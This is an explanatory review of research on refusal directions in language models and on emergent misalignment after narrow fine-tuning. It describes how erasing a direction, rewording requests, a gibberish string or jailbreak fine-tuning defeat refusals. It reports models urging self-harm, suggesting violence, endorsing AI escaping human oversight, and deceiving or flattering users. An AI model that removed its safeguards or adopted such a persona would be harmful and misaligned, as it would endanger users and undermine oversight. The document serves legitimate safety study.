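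The optimized directions were more precise than the averaged ones. In seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, erasing the averaged direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, and erasing the optimized direction lowered them by about 40% less on average. The largest Qwen model fell from 70.8 to 63.3 with the averaged direction but only to 67.9 with the optimized one. Part of the drop was therefore due to the averaged direction's imprecision. Every model still lost some points with the optimized direction, so part of the drop may be a real effect of removing refusal.

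They also looked for regions of directions that control refusal. If two perpendicular directions both control refusal, and so does every direction between them, there are infinitely many refusal directions. The same can hold with three or more perpendicular directions, and the researchers call the resulting region a concept cone. They found cones with several dimensions.

Several directions can each be necessary and sufficient for the same behaviour. Suppose a network refuses whenever two signals, carried along perpendicular directions, add up to more than 10. A harmful request produces 6 on each, for a total of 12, so the network refuses. Erasing either signal lowers the total to 6, and the network complies. A harmless request produces 1 on each, so the network complies, but adding 10 to either signal raises the total to 12, and it refuses. Both directions pass Arditi and colleagues' tests.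 Passing the tests therefore shows that a direction can control refusal, but other directions may control it too.

Erasing one direction may change how strongly the model expresses another, even if the two are perpendicular, because later layers mix what earlier ones produce. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, called representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected throughout the network. They report several refusal directions that meet this standard and conclude that distinct mechanisms drive refusal. This is stronger evidence for distinct mechanisms than a cone is, but an optimizer can find directions that change refusal under intervention even if the network hardly uses them otherwise.

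Models may refuse a request because it is dangerous, breaks a content policy, is too vague, or asks for something they cannot do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but those for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to those for vague or impossible requests.

Pushing the model along any of the 11 directions nevertheless made it refuse more harmful requests and wrongly refuse more harmless ones, in a similar trade-off each time. Erasing directions left several components of refusal in place. The paper's explanation is that the kinds of refusal share a common core, with additional features for each kind that shape the style of the reply. If so, "a single direction" would be a fair description of only the core, not of refusal as a whole. *Minionese* (2026),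 a study of safety across languages, likewise treats the later findings as complicating the original result without overturning it.

### Refusing to act

All these experiments tested refusal in conversation, where a model declines to write something. Developers increasingly connect models to tools, which are software functions for tasks such as sending email, deleting files or moving money. Refusing then means not taking an action. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks in conversation and with tools. They also tried giving the models tools but instructing them to reply in ordinary prose. The table gives the share of tasks each model refused.

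| Model | Conversation | Tools available, reply in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
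| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Every model refused less often when told to use the tools, and much of the drop came as soon as the tools were available. The gap also appeared in 250 scenarios where the harm was a breach of privacy. The smaller Llama model refused to disclose a third party's private information 99.6% of the time in conversation, but 0.4% of the time when it could send the message. For gpt-oss, the difference in those scenarios was not statistically significant.

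The models still registered harm when they used tools. A direction computed from conversations separated harmful from harmless requests there too, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But while models in conversation often refused requests that registered as only mildly harmful, with tools they generally complied until the signal was considerably stronger.

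Rodríguez and colleagues then weakened the refusal direction by varying amounts. They multiplied the amount subtracted by a dose, where 0 changes nothing and 1 erases the direction completely. In the worked example, a dose of 0.5 would reduce the harmful average's extent along **r** from 9 to 4.5. They looked only at tasks that a model initially refused in both settings, and ignored doses so high that the model could no longer do harmless tasks. In every model where they could measure both, it took a lower dose to overcome refusals to use tools than refusals in conversation.

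The researchers call this "suggestive evidence", because a direction may be more relevant to one setting than to the other. A test that reworded requests instead of using a direction gave a consistent result. In the larger Llama model, rewording overcame every refusal to use tools but no refusals in conversation within the same number of attempts. That test used only 8 to 12 tasks per model, and the gap was small in Ministral, where rewording overcame 100% of refusals to use tools and 92% of refusals in conversation.

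These results also bear on the number of directions. The harm directions computed from conversation and from tool use had a cosine of only 0.22 to 0.71, compared with at least 0.94 for two estimates from the same setting. In the seven models with a conventional design, partly different sets of neurons contributed to the two directions. This pattern did not hold in gpt-oss, which sends each word through a few of its many sub-networks.

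A direction measured in conversation may therefore describe only part of how a model refuses when it can act. However, the researchers judged refusals differently in the two settings, checking for a tool call when the model could act and using a second model as judge in conversation. They also switched off extended reasoning where they could, so a model that thinks at length before acting might behave differently.

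### What one control implies about the machinery behind it

Changing a model's refusal direction can show that refusal depends on it, but not how much other computation is involved or whether another direction also controls refusal. The direction contributes one number per word, and a good deal of computation happens before and after it.

Arditi and colleagues traced part of what produces the refusal signal in the smallest Qwen model. Attention heads are components that carry information from one word to another, and the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the text of the request. When the researchers added a string of near-gibberish that stopped the model from refusing, these heads shifted towards the string and away from the request, and the signal along the refusal direction fell to about the level of a harmless request. They studied only one model and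 one string, but the finding suggests that other parts of the network process the request and the refusal direction carries the result.

Post-training may build refusal partly on something the network already represents. The researchers took refusal directions from four chat models and looked for them in the pre-trained versions, which do not refuse. Harmful requests produced a strong signal along those directions there too. This seems to conflict with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the refusal direction in OLMo-3 had only a weak precursor before post-training.

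One possible reason for the conflict is that chat models refuse most harmful requests, so subtracting a model's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones captures harm as well as refusal. Arditi and colleagues accept that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by measuring them at different points in the prompt, and found that they behave differently.

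The yoga reply shows that the direction triggers a refusal but does not supply its content. The researchers added the same direction to every harmless request, so it could not have contained anything about yoga. Yet the model explained its refusal by saying that poses can strain the body, a reason it must have put together from its general knowledge. Erasing the direction removes the trigger but leaves the model able to word a refusal. The altered Llama model still wrote out a standard refusal sentence when the researchers asked for one.

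A single direction can control refusal even if the reasoning behind it is complex, because refusing is close to a yes-or-no choice, and such a choice can come down to one number. The more informative finding is that the same direction worked for many kinds of harmful request and that altering it disturbed little else. The researchers also ruled out directions that merely block the opening words of a refusal. Considerations about very different harms evidently affect the model's behavior through this one direction, so anyone who can alter it can override all of them together.

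This result is consistent with post-training having added a small, separate refusal mechanism, and equally consistent with refusal drawing on everything the model knows about harm. The two tests can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because both act on the single direction and neither measures what feeds into it.

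## Can narrow training data reverse a model's broader values?

The refusal experiments hardly tested a model's broader disposition, which should also show in its answers to ordinary questions, such as how to earn extra money. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned only on flawed code began giving harmful answers to such questions. They named the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

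### Insecure code

The main experiment fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for help with an ordinary programming task, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, Betley and colleagues explain that they deleted every comment in the code, checked variable names and searched for words related to security. The training data therefore contained insecure code without any stated bad intent.

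The fine-tuned model's answers to questions unrelated to programming changed too. In examples listed in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for eradicating humanity.

Betley and colleagues measured the effect with eight open-ended questions, and then with 48 more that they had preregistered, or fixed in advance. The second set is a useful check because questions chosen while developing an experiment may be the ones where the effect is strongest. The rate fell on the second set. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight questions and 5.7% of the time on the 48. One of *Nature*'s referees pointed out that every other model gave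 misaligned answers to the preregistered questions only about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied with results for GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model, which had much higher rates than GPT-4o. GPT-4o had higher rates than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so greater ability did not protect these models.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had only been pre-trained, to see whether post-training causes the effect. Such a model does not reliably answer questions, so they asked it to complete the code of a simple web page that replies to a visitor. The referee objected that this task resembles the training data. They answered that the replies often had nothing to do with security flaws. For example, one reply told a bored visitor to go and hurt themselves. They conclude that post-training on human preferences is not the cause, though this test is further from ordinary conversation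 than the others.

### The same code for an honest reason

One control used the same insecure code and changed only the user's request. The user now gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned.

Because the code is identical in both datasets, neither its vocabulary, its flaws, nor the amount of training on bad code can be enough to produce the effect. The difference is that in the original data the assistant gives dangerous code to a user who has no reason to suspect it, while in the control it gives the user what they wanted. One referee took this as evidence that fine-tuning strengthens whatever motive would best explain the answers in the data. On that reading, the model learned something about what kind of assistant to be, and the programming was incidental.

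Another referee proposed a more modest reading, in which the educational request may serve as a strong cue. The model would learn to write insecure code when the cue is present and otherwise behave as before. The original data contain no such cue, so the new behaviour isn't confined to particular requests. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code that appeared only with a particular trigger, the model showed broad misalignment only when the trigger was present. Domingues and colleagues also cite later work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that some measures against emergent misalignment produced models that passed the usual tests but misbehaved in certain contexts. A clean result on ordinary questions therefore doesn't prove that the educational data left the model's disposition unchanged.

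The second referee also doubted that the finding was new. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that refusal depends on a single direction, so the referee did not find it surprising that narrow data could undo it. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal protects against misuse, where the user wants something harmful, whereas their models produced harm for users who wanted none. As a control, they had fine-tuned a "jailbroken" model to comply with harmful requests, similar to those several groups built in 2023. They say it behaved very differently from the model trained on insecure code. According to the commenter, however, the jailbroken GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 5.2% of the preregistered questions, against 5.7% for the insecure-code model. If those figures are right, the contrast between the two models comes mostly from the eight main questions.

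A second dataset, which contained only sequences of numbers with sinister associations, also produced misalignment, but only when the test questions imitated the format of the training data. Two control datasets of numbers, which GPT-4o had generated with benign instructions or none, did not produce misalignment.

### What counts as a misaligned answer

The answers are free text, so researchers use another language model to judge them. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

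The coherence floor is there because fine-tuning can damage a model, and a damaged model could otherwise be mistaken for a malicious one. After training on insecure code, the open-weight model Qwen-Coder-32B gave incoherent answers a third of the time and often responded to unrelated questions with code. A judge might well give a stray block of code a low alignment score, even though it is no sign of bad values.

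Even with the coherence floor, the misalignment rate depends on whether researchers divide by all answers or only the coherent ones. If 33 of 100 answers are incoherent and 6 are coherent and misaligned, the rate is 6% of all answers but 9% of the 67 coherent ones. The threshold of 30 also means that a mediocre answer, such as one that scores 40 for alignment, does not count as misaligned, so a misalignment rate of 20% does not mean that the other 80% of answers were good.

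### A stronger effect from bad advice

After training on insecure code, Qwen-Coder-32B gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and the ordinary chat version of the same model did not become misaligned at all. To get a clearer case to study, Turner, Soligo and colleagues created three new datasets in which a user asks an innocent question and the assistant gives harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or investing.

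Turner and colleagues then got the 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to give misaligned answers to the eight questions between 18% and 39% of the time, with fewer than 1% of its answers incoherent. They summarize the improvement as 40% misaligned and 99% coherent, compared with 6% and 69% previously (elsewhere they give the earlier coherence as 67%). Because incoherent answers were so rare, general damage to the model cannot explain much of the effect.

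They also checked whether the models were just repeating the advice they had learned. For the model trained on extreme sports, 90% of the misaligned answers were not about sport. Training on medical advice did not make the models talk more about medicine. The models often talked about money whatever their training data, presumably because some of the eight questions lead to the topic, including one about making a quick buck.

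The effect appeared in all nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. A Llama model with one billion weights gave 9% misaligned answers with 95% coherence. The effect was weaker in Gemma models. When fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of using LoRA, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model gave 36% misaligned answers after one pass through the data, while a 12-billion-weight Gemma model reached 10% only after three passes. The broad effect therefore doesn't depend on LoRA forcing the model to learn something simple and general.

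A much smaller change also produced misalignment. The researchers applied rank-1 LoRA, which changes weights along only one direction, to a single block of weights in one of the 48 layers of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on sports, 16% on medicine and 21.5% on finance, and more than 99.5% of its answers were coherent. So the change can be about as narrow as Arditi and colleagues' deletion of the refusal direction.

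It isn't clear how bad the training data have to be to cause misalignment. Turner and colleagues found that training on more dangerous medical advice produced markedly more misalignment than training on advice that was merely wrong. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, cited by Betley and colleagues, found slightly more misalignment after subtle errors than after obvious ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed good examples into the data, misalignment appeared once about 25% of the medical examples were bad, but with insecure code it took about 75%. A few bad examples in a large and otherwise sound dataset may therefore do little, at least in these domains.

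### Doubts about the measurements

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, argue that these rates are less reliable than they seem. Many studies use around 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. The judges are language models, which can be sensitive to small changes in wording, and many researchers prompt them with leading phrases, such as a worry that the answer might be harmful.

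Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers in several ways to measure how much the judging matters. The share of answers rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. The treatment of threshold scores probably matters because judges tend to give round numbers, so many answers could score exactly 30, the threshold. If one study reports 4% and another 12%, the difference may therefore come entirely from the scoring.

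How researchers combine repeated answers matters at least as much. Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the worst of ten answers. If a model gives a misaligned answer 5% of the time and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is misaligned is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. At a rate of 20%, the chance is 89%. Their high harmfulness scores are therefore compatible with a model that usually behaves well.

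Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material. The model gave misaligned responses in 5.88% of its coherent answers after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and in 4.52% after training on scatological answers. These rates are close to the 6% that insecure code produced in Qwen-Coder-32B, although the model and the scoring differed. Some of the misalignment that researchers attribute to harmful data may therefore come from training on anything unusual. Such training could weaken the effects of a model's earlier training, just as everyday examples weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

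Anders Cairns Woodruff and Jonathan Bostock, whose experiments Gupta and colleagues repeated, interpreted their results differently, as further cases of emergent misalignment. If they are right, harmless data can also cause emergent misalignment, and the idea that a model picks up the motive behind harmful answers needs amending, because this data had no harmful motive behind it. Either way, a rate of around 5% is weak evidence that harm in the training data caused the misalignment, though rates of 40% are much harder to explain without that harm.

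A commenter on Turner and colleagues' post questions how far misalignment spreads beyond the subject of the training data. Training on code produced weak misalignment in answers to questions about life. Training on bad advice produced much more, but in that case both the training data and the test consisted of people asking in plain English what to do. The commenter concludes that misalignment does not spread easily between domains, and that the two papers together show this despite claiming the opposite. Turner and colleagues reply that they count different subjects as different domains, and that a mistaken vitamin recommendation is very different from advising someone to murder her husband. The commenter sees both as bad advice, which the model may already represent as one thing.

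### A test with eight behaviours

Domingues and colleagues, a team at ETH Zürich that shares three members with Gupta's, built a benchmark called EMERGE to address these problems. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets that earlier researchers had used to produce emergent misalignment, producing 104 models. Twelve of the datasets had a matched control with the same questions but good answers.

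They tested each model on 3,202 questions, roughly 400 for each of eight kinds of misbehaviour:

- making up facts;
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear;
- deception;
- giving dangerous instructions;
- hostility towards humans, such as wanting AI to escape oversight;
- abusive language;
- discrimination;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

To make sure they were measuring spread beyond the training subject, the researchers removed questions on any subject that appeared in a model's training data, so a model trained on false medical answers was asked no medical questions. They dropped a behaviour if fewer than 100 of its questions remained. When averaging the eight behaviours, they also left out any that a model was trained on directly.

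Domingues and colleagues use the familiar thresholds of 30 and 50, but they report a change instead of a rate. If a model misbehaved at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ after it, the shift is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

The shift is the increase in a model's rate of misbehavior divided by the largest increase possible. It is 0 if the rate didn't change and 1 if the model now always misbehaves. If the rate went from 60% to 80%, it rose 20 points out of a possible 40, so the shift is 0.5. If it went from 0% to 20%, it also rose 20 points, but out of a possible 100, so the shift is 0.2.

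Across all models and behaviours, the average shift was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for their controls, so fine-tuning on good answers to the same questions made the models very slightly better behaved. The harmful shift must therefore come from the answers, not from the subjects or from fine-tuning itself. The exception was the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 model, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, a control that shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure version.

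The table gives each model's average shift over the 13 datasets, along with the changes in ability and in coherent answers, in percentage points. The ability score averages results on a science exam, school mathematics and a test of following instructions.

| Model | Average shift | Ability | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 14 billion weights | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
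| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within two points of their original ability, which supports Betley and colleagues' claim that their models had lost no noticeable ability. The shift also had little to do with lost ability. For the four behaviours that judges score against a correct answer, the correlation between the shift and the change in ability was never stronger than −0.27. But the averages hide some large losses, such as a 10.6-point drop on the science exam after training on false legal answers. Training on wrong mathematics lowered mathematics scores by 22.6 points, but Domingues and colleagues excluded mathematics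 from the ability score because the data taught the models to get it wrong.

The share of coherent answers fell by 11 to 27 points in six models, but hardly at all in Turner and colleagues' models. The two groups used different data and questions, so the reason for the difference is hard to determine. Because of the drop, the misbehaviour rates describe a smaller and perhaps unusual selection of each model's answers. Domingues and colleagues checked whether this affected their results by recomputing every shift on only the questions that had usable answers both before and after fine-tuning. The ranking of the results stayed the same.

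They ran a similar check on the thresholds, using 15 combinations of cut-offs. The ranking of the models and the size of the shifts barely changed. Gupta and colleagues' criticism therefore applies most strongly to small sets of questions and low rates, since the choice of cut-off matters much less with thousands of questions and large effects.

The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, look almost immune, but another result suggests that they hardly learned the behavior they were trained on, which counts against better safety training as the explanation. When the researchers trained the models to make up facts, the six older models did so far more often on subjects outside the training data, with shifts between 0.48 and 1.00. Gemma 4 shifted by 0.01 and Qwen3.8 by 0.00, though only 23 questions remained for this test. A model that has not learned the narrow behavior cannot generalize it.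 Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and LoRA reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

### How broad the change is

EMERGE partly supports the commenter's doubt about code. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. But the same models became more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18, which those questions missed. Training on false mathematics also scored zero on the eight questions but shifted deception by 0.31.

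The eight questions are generally a good measure of how much a model has changed, but they poorly capture how it has changed. Their rate correlated strongly with the average shift (0.84), but two fine-tuned models with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most. Still, the behaviours mostly rose and fell together. After Domingues and colleagues removed the differences between datasets, a single common factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation between models. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to be largely a single phenomenon, though deception and help with weapons vary partly independently.

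Deception shifted most, by 0.43 on average, but this result needs the most caution. The questions come from a benchmark that pressures a model to deny something true. Gupta and colleagues complain that it blurs deception with following instructions, and the original models already failed it 40% to 70% of the time. Gemma 4's rate rose from 70% to about 83%, which counts as a shift of more than 0.4 because the rate had so little room to rise. The judges also agreed only moderately with a human annotator about deception (0.44 and 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with about 0.6 over all eight behaviours.

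### Is "reversed" the right word?

If a model's values had reversed, it would mostly behave badly where it used to behave well. The table gives rough estimates of how often this happens, made by adding the average rise that Domingues and colleagues report to each model's original rate. It covers Ministral 3, which changed most, and the smaller Qwen3 model, whose shift is close to the average. The figures are percentages of coherent answers.

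| Behaviour | Ministral 3, before → after | Qwen3 (8 billion), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 58 → 85 | 56 → 74 |
| Making up facts | 31 → 81 | 35 → 55 |
| Discrimination | 10 → 73 | 7 → 30 |
| Dangerous instructions | 10 → 68 | 7 → 23 |
| Abusive language | 2 → 65 | 1 → 19 |
| Sycophancy | 20 → 56 | 26 → 42 |
| Hostility towards humans | 0 → 46 | 0 → 24 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 8 → 25 | 7 → 10 |

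"Reversed" is a fair description of Ministral 3's results on several behaviours. Its rate of abusive answers rose from about one in fifty to about two in three. But this model also lost the most ability and nearly a quarter of its coherent answers, and Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its score may reflect that damage. The Qwen3 model misbehaved much more often after fine-tuning, but on six of the eight behaviours most of its coherent answers still did not count as misaligned. The exceptions were deception, where the original model already failed more than half the time, and making up facts.

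These tests also push models towards misbehaviour, since each question targets one of the eight kinds. The highest rates on Betley and colleagues' more neutral questions were around half. They cite Chua and colleagues, whose GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 40% to 51% of the time after training on bad legal, medical or security advice or on insecure code. Researchers usually sample many answers to each question, and the same model can answer kindly on one try and cruelly on the next. Betley and colleagues guess that several personas, some of them misaligned, compete to produce each answer.

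The hostile answers may be the strongest evidence of a reversal. Before fine-tuning, the models almost never endorsed statements in favour of AI seizing power or escaping human control. Afterwards, six of them did so in roughly a quarter to a half of their coherent answers. A model that had only forgotten some of its training would be more likely to give vague or mistaken answers than to adopt a view it used to reject. However, the questions ask whether the model agrees with a statement, so a model that had become more agreeable would also endorse more of these statements.

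Betley and colleagues remark that a model telling a user to commit suicide is a serious problem even if it happens a few percent of the time, but they deliberately avoid saying that their models have misaligned goals. In one experiment on deception, it made no important difference whether the prompt said the model would gain points or lose them. An agent with harm as a final goal, in Bostrom's sense, should attend to what serves that goal, but these models gave harmful answers without any sign of working towards a goal.

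## Why does narrow data change so much at once?

When a user needed money quickly, a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Nothing in advice about cars teaches that, so the training must have changed something the model uses for both subjects. Many researchers think this shared thing is a character.

### Characters learned in pre-training

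Pre-training text comes from many kinds of writers, including careful doctors, con artists, satirists and novelists writing villains. To predict it well, a model has to infer what kind of person is writing, because people who are reckless about one thing are often reckless about others. A persona is a character the model can represent and speak as, and post-training makes the helpful assistant the default. On the persona account, fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes the model more likely to speak as a worse character, and so to show that character's other habits too.

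A made-up example shows how a few bad answers could matter so much. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is a careful adviser rather than a reckless one, and that a careful adviser gives bad advice in 1% of answers and a reckless one in 50%. A reckless adviser is therefore 50 times as likely to give a bad answer, so each bad answer divides the odds by 50. After one, the odds are about 2 to 1 that the adviser is careful. After two, they are about 25 to 1 that the adviser is reckless, and the model should predict reckless advice on any topic.

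The same arithmetic would explain why training on insecure code had no broad effect when the user wanted the code for a computer security class. Both advisers would supply it for that purpose, so supplying it doesn't change the odds. But training does not literally calculate odds. It adjusts the weights to make the training answers more probable, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether those adjustments amount to a conclusion about a character.

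### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters in GPT-4o, the model in the car-maintenance example. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's pre-training text. This is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, here 2.1 million. Researchers call these directions features and usually interpret a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

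They then compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 open-ended questions, and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to its activations as it wrote. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment best.

The most effective feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on role-play prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona. When they steered the original GPT-4o towards it, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. In both cases they limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

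The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one without any steering. The activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test at that level.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". It is easier to explain how so little information had this effect if the character already existed in the model.

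However, the method favours the conclusion that fine-tuning draws on a character the model already had. An autoencoder trained on pre-training text describes every change in terms of the pre-trained model's existing features, so it could easily miss a character that fine-tuning built from scratch. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which applied the same approach to four open-weight models.

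Vetter and colleagues also compared steering features that seemed likely to cause misalignment with steering random ones. They chose 126 features whose descriptions suggested jailbreaking, manipulation, sarcasm and similar themes, and 25 of these produced misalignment when steered. The most effective made a 27-billion-weight Gemma model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. In the three smaller models, the chosen features produced average rates of 2.2% to 4.6% at their best settings, while features picked at random from the same pool produced 0.2% or less. So steering an arbitrary feature does not make a model malicious, and even most of the likely candidates had very little effect.

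### Taking the characters away during training

Both of these studies found their features by looking at models that fine-tuning had already changed. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) instead decided what to look for in advance. He gave a 14-billion-weight Qwen chat model the same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in activations over its words came from how the model represented the speaker.

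Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and sport, and extracted a four-dimensional subspace from each. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means that two subspaces coincide, while random subspaces of that size overlapped by less than 0.001. The model therefore represents a reckless speaker in a partly similar way whether the subject is programming or sport.

He then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while erasing the subspace from its activations at every step. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, and the average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left misalignment at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, also produced misaligned answers. Their share grew with how strongly it was added and reached 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent.

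These effects are large, but it is uncertain what the erasure removed. The model no longer gave bad advice even on the training subject, so it lost the narrow behaviour that the data taught as well. Nadaf measured both outcomes with the same alignment score, so they aren't independent, and did not test the model's general abilities after the erasure. The model may have lost a disposition to be reckless or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

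The timing of the erasure also mattered. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model normally and erased the subspace only while the model answered questions, misalignment fell by just 36%. The finished model may have had other ways to express what it had learned, or erasing the subspace at that stage may be a weaker intervention. His measurement is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

He also tested whether training responds to the motive behind the data by calculating the first weight update for insecure code and for the same code requested for educational reasons. The insecure-code update moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the educational update did on 69% of his groups of test questions, as the odds example would predict. But the difference was only about 7% of the movement that both updates shared, and an update on harmless chat moved the model further than either.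 After full training, the educational models gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time and the insecure-code models 1.8% to 5.2%. The control that defined emergent misalignment in GPT-4o did not work in this smaller model, so this experiment offers little evidence that the model drew a conclusion about the motives of the data's author.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, got a result that seems to contradict Nadaf's main one. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice and steered it away from a persona direction throughout training. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs, and from 24.0% to 51.2% in one run. Steering along random directions instead gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

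A difference between the two interventions could explain this. Suppose the model fits the training data best when its activations extend 4 units along the persona direction, and they start at 0. If the researchers subtract 5 throughout training, the weights must learn to produce 9 for the rest of the network to receive 4. When the subtraction stops, the activations are left at 9. Erasure sets the extent to 0 whatever the weights produce, so producing more along that direction doesn't improve the fit. Drake and Eberstadt also believe that training overcompensated for the steering.

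Nadaf notes that Drake and Eberstadt also erased a direction during training, in models of two other sizes, and that misalignment fell in both. The studies therefore agree that the direction has a causal role, but that does not make suppressing it safe. Nadaf lists two attempts by other researchers to penalize such directions during training, and in both the models learned to evade the penalty.

### Whether different data lead to the same place

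If bad advice about medicine, money and sport all activate one character, the resulting models should have changed in the same direction, and Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team found the direction by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many different misaligned models made them less so. The directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

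Much of this agreement may come from the similarity of the datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) confirms that the directions are very similar when the training data consist of requests for advice or general chat, but their similarity to directions from models trained on code was low and sometimes negative. In the paper's causal test, on a 32-billion-weight OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own direction reduced misalignment, but ablating the direction from a copy trained on insecure code increased it.

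The measured similarity between directions also depends on the method. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make two unrelated directions look alike. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction. With the correction, the cosine between their directions for financial and sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest corrected cosine between any two of their four datasets was 0.27, for code and medicine. Two models trained separately on the same code data had a cosine of about 0.8.

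Other evidence suggests that fine-tuned models share some of their internal mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three separately fine-tuned copies of a three-billion-weight Qwen model. It finds three attention heads that all the copies used, and activations at those heads from one copy could partly replace those from another. Nadaf measured very similar shifts (0.90, against 0.11 for random changes) in three of Turner and colleagues' models, but all three had learned from bad advice.

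How far bad behavior spreads after narrow fine-tuning may depend more on the kind of task than on the subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that models that learned to tutor badly in one subject also tutored badly in others, and that changing the task reduced the spread much more than changing the subject did. This bears on the dispute over whether bad advice about vitamins and bad advice about a husband belong to different domains. The subjects differ, but the assistant is advising someone in both cases, so the model may learn the narrower character of a bad adviser rather than that of a villain.

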